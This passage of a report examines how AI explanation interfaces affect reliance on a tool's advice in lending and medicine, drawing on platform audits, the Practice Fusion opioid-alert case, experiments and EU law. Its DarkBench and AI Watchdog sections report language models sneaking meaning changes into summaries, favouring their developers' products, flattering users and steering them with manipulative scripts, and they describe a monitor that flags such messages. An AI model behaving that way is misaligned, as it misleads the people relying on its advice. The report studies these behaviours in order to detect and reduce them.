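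The 34% is the rate for a single reason on an account that never commented, not the share of all TikTok explanations that are false. Mousavi and colleagues also found many other reasons that did not match what their accounts had done, and explanations always included something generic, such as the video being popular in the user's country. Such a reason may be true, but the user learns little from it about why TikTok chose this video over other popular ones.

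Mousavi and colleagues knew what their accounts had done but not how TikTok's system had used it. If an account had commented on similar videos, they could not have told whether the comments affected its recommendations. The Facebook audit partly avoided this limit because Andreou and colleagues had chosen the audience themselves, so they knew the true reasons for that part of the process. The TikTok audit also could not show why TikTok gave a false reason, since a programming error could produce it as easily as a decision to make recommendations look more personal.

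It is hard to tell whether TikTok has corrected the problem. Researchers at the Slovak institute KInIT tried to repeat earlier audits of how TikTok personalises its recommendations. KInIT's *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok* describes this as very difficult because the platform changes constantly. The researchers often had to rewrite their code during the seven-month project, and even small changes to the platform could affect the results. An audit of explanations would face the same difficulty, so the 2024 figures may already be out of date.

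A bank could run a similar check on its loan tool quite cheaply by comparing every factual statement in a sample of explanations, such as "two late payments last year", with the applicants' files. This would catch invented facts, but not unfaithful explanations that cite true ones.

### Practice Fusion's paid alerts

Practice Fusion supplied software for patient records to tens of thousands of American healthcare providers, generally for free. It earned money from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts that appeared while a doctor was treating a patient. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, describes how the company designed one set of alerts to increase sales of extended-release opioids, highly addictive painkillers that act over a long period. The statement does not name the drug company that paid for these alerts, but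 a later charging document, the department's *Information*, identifies it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin.

The alerts followed fixed rules and did not explain an AI model's output. The case is still useful for judging explanation interfaces because the alerts were meant to support professionals' decisions, and the emails show how the company designed them and why.

Purdue was concerned that doctors were prescribing lower doses as the dangers of opioids became better known. Purdue and Practice Fusion had discussed software that would screen patients for a history of substance abuse, but did not pursue it. In 2015, a Practice Fusion employee estimated that a pain alert would bring Purdue 2,777 additional patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in opioid revenue. The employee told colleagues to keep the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to Purdue in person.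 Purdue agreed to pay $959,700 for the alerts and a related analysis. The contract stated that the project would follow evidence-based guidelines and would not encourage the use of Purdue's products.

The software worked in three steps:

1. It encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a detailed questionnaire about the pain.
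3. If the patient had repeated scores of 4 or more, or had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire, it told the doctor to make a treatment plan and offered a menu of nine options.

The menu listed treatments alphabetically and gave opioids, including extended-release ones, the same prominence as physical therapy, ordinary painkillers and surgery. Purdue's marketers had asked for extended-release opioids to be included. Both companies had read new guidelines from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that reserved these drugs for severe, continuous pain in patients already taking other opioids. The menu offered them for moderate pain and to patients who had never taken an opioid.

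None of this required a false statement. Extended-release opioids are a treatment for pain, and the alphabetical list looked neutral, but it concealed that the guidelines ranked some options far above others. The menu did not have to name a brand either, because Purdue had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids and so would gain from almost any increase in their use. Chromik and colleagues' 2019 catalogue included a hypothetical case of providers withholding important reasons for commercial gain, and Practice Fusion admitted to something close to it.

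### What the alerts did to prescribing

The alerts appeared about 230 million times between July 2016 and spring 2019. Doctors who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because the software showed the treatment menu for patients in pain, whose doctors might have prescribed more opioids anyway. But the statement that Practice Fusion accepted also includes a heading saying that the alerts resulted in additional prescriptions. *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions*, an analysis of the settlement, puts the number in the tens of thousands.

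If there were fewer than 100,000 additional prescriptions, the alerts caused less than one for every 2,300 times they appeared. The rate per treatment decision would be higher, because many of the alerts only asked for a pain score. Even so, an effect of this size would be almost impossible to detect in a laboratory. In the JAMA trial on respiratory failure, 457 clinicians judged about 2,700 cases with AI predictions, and such an effect would change roughly one of those decisions. An experiment of the usual size can therefore miss serious harm that an interface does across a country.

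The companies had reasons to reconsider the programme. In December 2016, Practice Fusion showed Purdue data in which only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain afterwards, the lowest share among the five drug types compared. These patients may have been harder to treat, so the figure does not prove that the drugs worked less well. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the programme, but the documents Practice Fusion then provided for legal review left out the programme's commercial purpose. The alerts continued for more than two years after the meeting.

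### What the settlement established

Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million, including more than $26 million in criminal fines and forfeited proceeds. The company admitted taking kickbacks for the pain alerts, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The settlement also covered thirteen other arrangements in which drug companies allegedly paid for alerts to increase their sales, but no court decided whether those allegations were true.

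The charges concerned the payment, not the design of the menu. If Practice Fusion had built the menu carelessly, without being paid, doctors would have seen the same misleading list, but there would have been no kickback to prosecute. Its agreement with the government required the company to hire an independent organisation to approve any future sponsored alerts, and to publish documents about what it had done. The company denied the government's later accusation that it had broken the agreement. According to EHRIntelligence, the two sides settled the dispute in 2022 with a $200,000 fine and an eleven-week extension of the agreement.

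Cases of vendors taking money to design software that influences prescribing seem to be rare, at least among those that prosecutors pursue. *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* lists settlements with six vendors of health-record software, worth $379.8 million in total. Most of the alleged kickbacks were for promoting the software, and only one case concerned influencing doctors to prescribe opioids. Any undetected cases would not appear in the list.

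The most practical lesson for the bank is to ask who pays for the tool. A vendor might offer it free because an insurer sponsors it and wants "approve with payment insurance" listed as an option for every risky applicant. The employee would see an ordinary menu, and nothing in the applicant's file would reveal the sponsorship.

### Tests of how chatbots present advice

Practice Fusion's employees had to write each option in the menu. A language model writes new text for every case, so testers have to examine a sample of its answers. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, gave 14 models 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour. Three of these models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, then judged the answers. The well-known result that roughly half of the conversations contained a dark pattern includes behaviour with little bearing on decision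 support, such as pretending to be the user's friend. Three of the categories are closer to how a loan tool might present its advice:

| Behaviour | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it ("sneaking") | 79% | 52% (GPT-4o) | 94% (Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro) |
| Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 1% (Mistral 7B) | 64% (GPT-4) |
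| Shading the truth to suit the user's views (sycophancy) | 13% | 1% (Claude 3 Opus) | 32% (Mistral 7B) |

Sneaking would matter most at the bank. If an applicant missed two payments while in hospital, a summary that mentions only "a history of missed payments" would change how the employee sees the case. But the prompts were adversarial, so the 79% does not measure how often a model distorts an ordinary document. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may behave very differently.

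Kran and colleagues could not test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots. A vendor could use such instructions to make a model defend every recommendation, so this is a serious gap for decision tools. The paper also concludes that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. The models' answers alone cannot establish that intent, since training can produce such a preference unintentionally. The judges were also not entirely neutral, as the Gemini judge found less favouritism in Gemini's answers than the other two judges did.

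Later tests have begun to examine how such answers affect people. According to *AI Watchdog*, ImpactBench simulates longer conversations to estimate their effects on users. In *AI Watchdog*'s own study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that followed a manipulative script. Participants flagged sycophantic messages only 4% of the time and followed the accompanying advice 77% of the time. Nobody received the same advice without the manipulation, so the 77% includes people who would have followed it anyway.

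*AI Watchdog* also cites a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products. Labelling the products "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect. The result may not apply to doctors or loan officers, but it casts some doubt on whether a line such as "supported by Purdue Pharma" would have been enough to protect Practice Fusion's users.

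### Why outsiders can seldom audit professional tools

Loan tools are harder for outside researchers to audit than Facebook or TikTok, where anyone can buy an advertisement or open an account. Only the banks that license a loan tool can use it, and its explanations appear on employees' screens beside confidential files. A researcher who sent a bank invented applications would at best receive its decision letters, which might not repeat what the employee saw. The applications could also break the law or leave false entries in credit records.

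Even when auditors get access to a system, they often don't examine its interface. Ibrahim and colleagues note that audits of decision aids typically test only how changing the inputs changes the outputs. Such an audit could show that a loan tool treats two neighbourhoods differently, but not whether the tool's explanations hide this from employees.

Seeing the screen may not be enough to identify manipulation either. Practice Fusion's alerts reached 97,000 healthcare providers in the first five months, and the menu probably looked to them like any other. The evidence of intent was in internal emails and a spreadsheet. According to its agreement with the US Department of Justice, the company did not disclose the conduct even after prosecutors had formally demanded documents about Purdue.

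The bank is better placed than an outside researcher to audit the tool. It can test the tool with pairs of invented applicants and compare the results with the explanations on the screen. It can also require the vendor, by contract, to disclose any sponsors and any measurements of how the display affects acceptance rates. But a bank that finds a problem has little reason to publish it, because the finding could expose its past decisions to challenge. Public evidence is therefore likely to come mostly from consumer platforms and prosecutions, and a lack of scandals about loan tools would be weak evidence that their explanations are honest.

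## Experiments on better interfaces

Researchers have tested several alternative interfaces, mostly in online experiments with laypeople. Some reduce overreliance substantially, but they usually take more effort to use or lead people to reject more good advice.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes users think before they can accept the AI's advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt snap judgements. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 people. For each photo of a meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation, and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

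The experiment tested three forcing designs. In one, the advice appeared only if participants clicked a button. In another, they answered first and could then revise. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the advice. Other participants saw the advice immediately or worked without AI. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
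|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by 16 points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Total accuracy hardly changed, so people must have lost about as many correct answers when the AI was right as they gained when it was wrong. The published averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. When Buçinca and colleagues counted the whole answer, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

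The benefits also depended on the person. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among participants who enjoy mental effort. The rise from 3% to 6% among the rest was not significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient, so the benefits were unequal only on the harder measure.

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that participants disliked the forcing designs, but the average ratings were milder. Asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, people gave the forcing designs 3.62 and immediate advice 3.78, a difference that was not significant. They did find the forcing designs more complex. The main evidence of dislike is that people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. Some of them may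 have noticed that its advice was bad.

Forcing designs have not always worked. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing with a language model. Their 214 participants reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Participants first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, "what if" questions about changing a step, both, or neither. People missed fewer errors with the questions about assumptions than with the "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from those who answered no questions. The advantage of the questions about assumptions is doubtful, because the paper's statistically adjusted accuracy results point in the opposite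 direction from the raw averages. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although they missed errors at the highest rate with them.

The simplest version for the bank would be to have employees enter a provisional decision before the score appears, so that they read the file at least once without knowing the tool's recommendation.

### Explanations that are easy to check

Interfaces can also make the AI's answers easier to check, rather than forcing people to spend more effort. In their maze experiments, where explanations reduced overreliance on hard mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied how easy the explanations were to use. One version showed the AI's suggested route as a line on the maze, and another listed the directions in words, such as "left, up, right". Both gave the same information, but people accepted more wrong answers with the written route, about as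 many as with no explanation.

In a small follow-up, the route changed colour where it illegally crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also relied less on wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The coloured route is a less useful model for real tools than the result suggests, because software that can detect an illegal step could reject the answer itself. Likewise, if the bank's tool can recognise a yearly salary entered as a monthly one, it should correct the figure or at least refuse to compute a score. The drawn route is a better model because it leaves the check to the person but makes it quick. The loan screen could do the same by showing the income figure beside the payslip line it came from, rather than mentioning it in a paragraph.

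*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, compares the maze task with a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The comparison holds only in one direction, because a legal route proves that the exit is right, but an illegal route does not prove that no legal route exists.

Fok and Weld also sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, including one on lending, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they did equally well when people saw only the AI's answer and a confidence figure. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations were checkable after the results had appeared, so hindsight may have influenced their judgments.

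Guo and colleagues dispute the conclusion, arguing that an explanation can help without confirming the answer, for instance by prompting people to use something they already know. A warning that the tool is unreliable for self-employed applicants doesn't show whether a particular recommendation is right, but it could lead an employee to rely more on the applicant's accounts. Easy checking is therefore a good design goal, but probably not a requirement for every useful explanation.

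The obvious way to make a language model's answers easier to check is to provide sources. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites an experiment in which answers that listed sources were associated with lower overreliance. This can be compatible with the finding by Fan and colleagues that citations make people trust wrong answers more, because their participants rated trust, not reliance, and readers have to open a citation for it to protect them.

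In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 208 people checked factual claims with an AI's verdict and two evidence documents available for each claim. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. They rated the evidence more useful than anything else on the screen. They still used the AI's verdict in 36% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 73% where it was right. Everyone had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents helped.

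A language model's explanation can be harder to use than a probability. In a visual puzzle task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people recovered from 16% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw a written explanation and from 38% when they saw the AI's probabilities. The differences between the four types of support narrowly missed statistical significance, so the result needs to be replicated.

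### Evidence for and against each option

Most decision tools recommend one option and give reasons for it. Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The tool gives evidence for and against each option, not necessarily with a recommendation, and the person weighs it. The loan screen would show evidence that the applicant will repay and evidence that they won't, without recommending refusal.

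Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, measured this evidence with a quantity called the weight of evidence. For an option *h* and a fact *x*, it is the logarithm of how much more likely the fact is if the option is true than if it is false:

weight of evidence = log [ P(*x* if *h* is true) ÷ P(*x* if *h* is false) ]

Suppose 30% of borrowers who default had an earlier late payment, compared with 10% of those who repay. The weight of a late payment in favour of default is log(0.30 ÷ 0.10) = log 3 ≈ 1.1. A positive weight is evidence for default, and a negative weight is evidence against it. If 20% of all borrowers default, a late payment raises the probability to 43%. The weights of several facts can be added if the facts are independent, but facts about a person's finances often are not.

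In the experiment, 302 people judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's recommendation with the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence but had to work out which price it supported. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without a recommendation. The AI was wrong about half of the 12 houses.

| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence for the AI's hidden choice | Evidence for and against every price |
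|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time | 18 minutes | 19 minutes | 18 minutes |

Showing evidence for every price reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 21 points and raised disagreement with correct ones by 7. People also attached more suitable probabilities to their answers. Showing only the evidence for the AI's hidden choice reduced agreement with wrong answers about as much but more than doubled disagreement with correct ones. People probably found it hard to tell which price the evidence supported, and they often relied on their own impressions instead.

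Whether the bank would gain depends on how often its tool is right. If the rates stayed the same in loan decisions, which have only two options, showing evidence on both would lead to more correct decisions only if the tool was right less than about 76% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, employees would catch about 2 more mistakes per 100 files but reject 6 more correct recommendations. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may remain the best choice for decisions made at scale, which could include consumer loans. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes evaluative AI as better suited to experts who have time to explore the options, because it takes more mental effort.

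Balanced evidence can still be wrong. For one house whose correct price was high, the model's evidence favoured a medium price and weighed strongly against a high one, and every participant chose medium. A model that gets a case wrong will usually get the evidence wrong too, and without a recommendation, people may feel that they reached the conclusion themselves. The study in which ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis was promising but too small to establish how experts would respond.

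### Showing less at first, or pairing explanations

Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce cognitive load in Anik and Bunt's experiment, and the short version shown first may leave out what people need to catch a mistake. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which deliberately omit information to make people think. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

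This experiment suggests that an interface should not withhold a useful explanation to make people think. It did not test progressive disclosure, because participants could not ask for the missing part. If the first screen of the loan tool has room for only three facts, it should prioritize facts that help the employee check the recommendation over those that only justify it.

People sometimes read too much into a short explanation. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose adding a second explanation to correct the likely misreading of the first. In their example, a chart shows that cholesterol contributes most to a patient's predicted heart attack risk, so the patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol is enough. A counterfactual then shows that slightly lower blood pressure together with more exercise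 would change the prediction. The chart also corrects the impression the counterfactual could give on its own, that blood pressure and exercise matter most.

A good pair should overlap enough for the reader to connect the two explanations, but not so much that the second is redundant. Xuan and colleagues express the benefit of adding explanation *Y* to explanation *X* as:

information gain = information in *Y* − information shared by *X* and *Y*

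By this standard, a counterfactual works well with a feature attribution chart for the same person. It works badly with a ranking of feature importance across all people, which overlaps with it too little, and with a list of decision rules, which overlaps with it too much. The formula is more of a guide than a measurement, since the paper gives no single way to calculate how much information an explanation contains.

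Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested the pairs on users. At the bank, a chart beside the statement "longer employment would have led to approval" could stop the employee from assuming that short employment was the main reason for a refusal. But the chart also gives the employee more to read, and if the vendor chose both explanations, they could hide the same factor.

### A separate assistant that warns of manipulation

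All of these remedies depend on the vendor to design the interface honestly. *AI Watchdog* instead adds a second program to monitor the AI, shown as an animated dog beside the chat window. When a separate language model classifies a message as manipulative, the dog barks, names the suspected tactic and asks the user to reconsider.

In the trip-planning and presentation tasks, the chatbot used manipulative tactics at ten fixed points. In one case, it praised a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than the alternative. The researchers compared five groups of 30 people:

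| | Followed the manipulative advice |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the chat that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warnings had a significant effect, reducing compliance by 18 points. Half of the people without warnings chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the warnings. Requiring a reply had no detectable benefit, but the two kinds of warning did not differ significantly, so the results don't establish that requiring a reply did harm.

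People who received dismissable warnings flagged only slightly more messages as manipulative than people without them (4.3% vs. 3.7%), possibly because they saw little reason to flag a message when a warning had already appeared. An evaluation that measured only whether people recognised manipulation would have missed the warnings' benefit.

The warnings were often wrong. On average, each person in the two groups with live warnings got about four false alarms in 18 ordinary messages, and the dog missed about one of the ten manipulative ones. Some of these may not be classifier errors, because the chatbot did not always follow its script exactly. Still, about three in ten alarms were false even though more than a third of the messages were manipulative. If only 5 of every 100 rationales at the bank were manipulative, the same error rates would produce about 4 correct alarms and 21 false ones,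 and employees would probably soon learn to ignore the dog.

The compliance rate also counts only manipulative advice, so it does not measure whether the warnings make people less likely to follow good advice too. A useful control would be a dog that barks at random. If it reduced compliance just as much, the warnings would be working by making people suspicious of advice in general.

### How to test an interface

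The same kind of control is important for explanations. A placebo explanation should match the real one in length and layout but give no reason that applies to the case. For instance, the bank could show some employees the explanation for a different applicant, after checking that it contains nothing obviously false. A third group would see only the recommendation. The difference between this group and the placebo group is the effect of seeing something that looks like an explanation, and the difference between the placebo group and the group shown real explanations is the effect of the reasons.

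Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced a model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, compared with 7 for highlighting random words. Without the random highlights for comparison, the whole gain would have looked like a benefit of the explanation. The uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap, so the meaningful highlights may have helped little or no more than the random ones.

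A test also has to include enough cases where the AI is wrong. To reliably detect a fall in overreliance from 40% to 30%, the bank would need about 350 decisions on wrong recommendations in each group. If each employee reviewed 40 files and the tool was wrong about eight of them, that would take at least 44 employees per group, and more in practice because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The test can include more errors than the tool normally makes, but the bank should then measure overreliance and underreliance separately and recalculate the total using the tool's real accuracy.

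Someone who approves or refuses loans at random will agree with half of the wrong recommendations, so 50% overreliance can result from guessing. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave their mazes four exits partly because guessing then produces only 25% overreliance.

Experiments on better interfaces should measure the decisions people make. Spillner and colleagues cite earlier work in which neither people's opinions of an explanation nor their results on substitute tasks predicted how well they made real decisions. Reading time is also an unreliable substitute. In their own study, a written explanation roughly quadrupled the time people spent before their final answer, compared with no explanation. But final answers that took less than two seconds were right 75% of the time, while those that took more than 20 seconds were right 67% of the time, probably because people hesitated over harder cases.

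Accuracy scores can also miss a general shift towards one answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared recommendations with interfaces that let people explore the evidence, in a task where 290 people looked for themes in texts. It measured separately how well people could tell whether a theme was present and how readily they answered yes. Measuring both would show the bank whether a new screen helps employees identify risky applicants or just makes them refuse more people.

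A disappointing result may mean that the explanation was bad, or that there was nothing to gain. Guo and colleagues offer a way to find out which. They calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the available information, and use this as a ceiling. Suppose the bank tests 100 old applications and counts correct decisions:

| Decision-maker | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Approves everyone without reading the files | 80 |
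| Employees with the recommendation only | 84 |
| Employees with the recommendation and an explanation | 85 |
| Ideal decision-maker with the complete files | 88 |

The information in the files is worth 8 decisions (88 − 80). Employees already capture 4 of these without an explanation, assuming that an ideal decision-maker who saw only their decisions could do no better than follow them. An explanation that only presents the same information differently can therefore add at most 4, and this one adds 1. If the ceiling had been 84.5 instead of 88, such an explanation could have added at most 0.5, and the bank could have skipped the trial.

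Guo and colleagues applied this method to the review-rating tasks of Bansal and colleagues and found that most of the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. The measured effects ranged from −2 to +1 points, so researchers could have used the framework to predict the lack of improvement before running the experiment.

The ceiling is an estimate, and it can be too high. With detailed files, a computer can find patterns that fit the test cases by chance and make the ideal decision-maker look perfect. Guo and colleagues reduce this risk by grouping similar cases and checking the result on data they had set aside. The estimate also requires the right answer for each application, which the bank knows for loans it approved but not for those it refused.

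### When friction protects and when it obstructs

Several remedies closely resemble designs catalogued as dark patterns. A 30-second wait on each of forty files adds 20 minutes to an employee's work, the same as the nested details in the earlier example, but the two delays make different actions harder.

| Step | Protects the employee's judgement | Obstructs it |
|---|---|---|
| A 30-second wait | Before the recommendation appears, while the file is open | Before the explanation opens |
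| An extra click | To see the recommendation | To see what lowered the score |
| A written reason | For accepting or rejecting the advice | Only for rejecting the advice |

Friction is suspicious if it makes accepting the recommendation the easiest way to finish the file. The bank can check for this by looking at the screen, without knowing what the vendor intended. But this check is not enough, because even a well-placed delay can do more harm than good.

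The second check is the effect on decisions. If the tool is right in a share *p* of cases, friction leads to more correct decisions only if:

(1 − *p*) × fall in overreliance > *p* × rise in underreliance

Suppose a required provisional decision lowers overreliance by 15 points and raises underreliance by 3. With a tool that is right 80% of the time, employees gain 3 correct decisions per 100 files and lose 2.4, a net gain of 0.6. If the step takes 30 seconds per file, it adds 50 minutes, which costs $25 at the earlier wage. That is worthwhile if a wrong decision costs the bank more than about $42. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, employees would gain 0.75 correct decisions and lose 2.85, so the step would do harm even if it took no time.

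In the waiting condition of the carbohydrate experiment, the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image, but the researchers had prepared the advice in advance. A vendor that copied this design would be using a false message to protect employees. The vendor could instead tell employees that the tool is holding back its recommendation so that they can read the file first. Buçinca and colleagues did not test whether a delay works as well when users know it is deliberate, and employees might resent such a delay more than one they believe to be technical.

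## Design guidance and legal requirements

Researchers and public bodies have published advice on how banks and vendors should design loan screens, but few have tested whether following it leads to better decisions. The law also sets some firm requirements, but most of them protect the loan applicant, and only a few concern the employee who reads the screen.

### Advice from researchers

Ehsan and Riedl think it unlikely that designers can eliminate explainability pitfalls completely. They suggest ways to find and avoid them at three levels:

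- Research: study more kinds of users, because a pitfall becomes visible only when people react to an explanation. One open question is how education and profession together affect a person's susceptibility.
- Design: encourage users to reflect on an explanation instead of simply accepting it.
- Organisations: train designers and users to recognise pitfalls, for instance through exercises in which they imagine what could go wrong. Staff should also learn to resist incentives such as adoption at all costs.

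At the design level, they recommend seamful design, an idea from research on computers built into everyday surroundings. A seamful product deliberately shows some of what a seamless one hides, such as how its parts fit together and where they fail, but leaves out details that would only distract. The loan screen might show "few self-employed applicants in the training data" or "income read from a blurred scan", so the employee knows where to look. But someone has to decide which details are distracting, and a vendor could count the postal code as one of them.

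Ehsan and Riedl's robot experiment revealed a pitfall but tested none of these remedies. Related experiments give mixed support. In the apartment experiment, a red message about the odd layout seemed to prevent the harm that showing the model's calculation otherwise caused, which suggests that a specific, well-timed warning can help. Ehsan and Riedl also propose "what if" prompts, but participants in the study by Ghosh and colleagues missed errors most often when they answered such questions, though those questions concerned the steps of a plan rather than a model's inputs. Training also has weak support, since briefing people about manipulative tactics did not significantly reduce compliance in *AI Watchdog*.

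Anik and Bunt want designers to ask "what could go wrong if this explanation works too well?" They propose labels that warn of an explanation's limits and state its non-goals (what it is not supposed to do). At the bank, a label could read "This chart shows what changed the score, not whether the score is correct or fair". They also want every explanation to show at least one appropriate next step, such as inspecting the data or referring the case to a person.

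Their 32-person experiment included neither labels nor next steps. But participants read some parts of a detailed explanation and overlooked others, so employees might overlook a label too. A "Sponsored" label had no significant effect in the shopping experiment, which is another reason for caution. The maze experiments suggest that next steps that make checking easier, such as a button that opens the payslip at the right line, are more promising. A "report a concern" button that leads to a long form would discourage employees from disagreeing.

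Anik and Bunt also recommend regular reviews of how explanations work under time pressure, and a shared register of the problems found. They suggest testing whether users understand an explanation's main limitations rather than whether they remember its content. The bank could test whether employees understand that the chart does not prove a higher income would have led to approval.

### Advice from public bodies

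The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021:

- Explanation: the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended users can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident.

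The third principle is close to faithfulness. It can conflict with the second, because a short explanation is easier to understand but leaves more out.

NIST did not test whether tools that follow the principles lead to better decisions. The apartment experiment suggests that the first three principles are not enough, since even a simple and accurate calculation made people worse at correcting a bad price. The model also priced an unusual apartment without any warning, which the fourth principle is meant to prevent.

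Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. The non-binding guidance describes six kinds of explanation, which cover the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, the data used, fairness, safety and performance, and the effects on people. Under the guidance, organisations should choose which to emphasise based on the setting and audience. A refused applicant may most need the reasons and a person to contact, while an employee using the tool may need to know how often it is wrong for similar applicants.

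To prepare the guidance, the two bodies asked citizens' juries when they would want an explanation from an AI system. The juries' answers are evidence of what people want, not of how explanations affect their decisions. Presenting all six kinds of explanation at once could overload anyone, so the guidance suggests layering them, with the most important information first. This is a form of progressive disclosure, for which the evidence is mixed.

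### The EU's bans on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The techniques must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. The harm may fall on someone else, so the ban could cover a screen that harms applicants by manipulating bank employees.

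*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amends the Act, confirms that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A vendor might break the ban if it padded an explanation with irrelevant statements to hide an outdated income figure. A regulator would still have to show that the technique was purposeful and the harm significant, and one refused consumer loan might not count as significant harm.

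An honest design mistake would probably fall outside the ban. A model that learned to write misleading rationales because employees rewarded them is a harder case. The Act covers techniques that distort behaviour even if that was not their objective, and according to one of its recitals (explanatory statements), the provider need not have intended the harm. But it is debatable whether a technique that nobody chose is "purposefully" manipulative.

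The EU's Digital Services Act has a broader ban. Since February 2024, it has prohibited online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Regulators don't have to prove significant harm. The ban does not cover practices that EU consumer or data protection law already regulates.

It also covers only platforms that spread users' content to the public, such as Facebook and TikTok, so a bank's internal loan tool is outside its scope. These platforms must also give users meaningful information about the main parameters that determined who saw an advertisement. An explanation that always names the most common attribute, as in the Facebook audit, would be hard to defend under this rule if a rarer attribute mattered more.

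### The Court of Justice on intelligible explanations

The most detailed European ruling on explanations arose after an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that assessment, the agency gave her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Vienna court that heard her case, this information even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

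An expert appointed by that court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule over about a year. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

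The words "actually applied" effectively require an explanation to be faithful to the model. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit explanation that cites stable employment although the model does not use it. Such an explanation would fail this requirement even if the applicant had just changed jobs. A fluent rationale from a language model would also fail if the language model had no access to the scoring model and guessed the wrong reasons.

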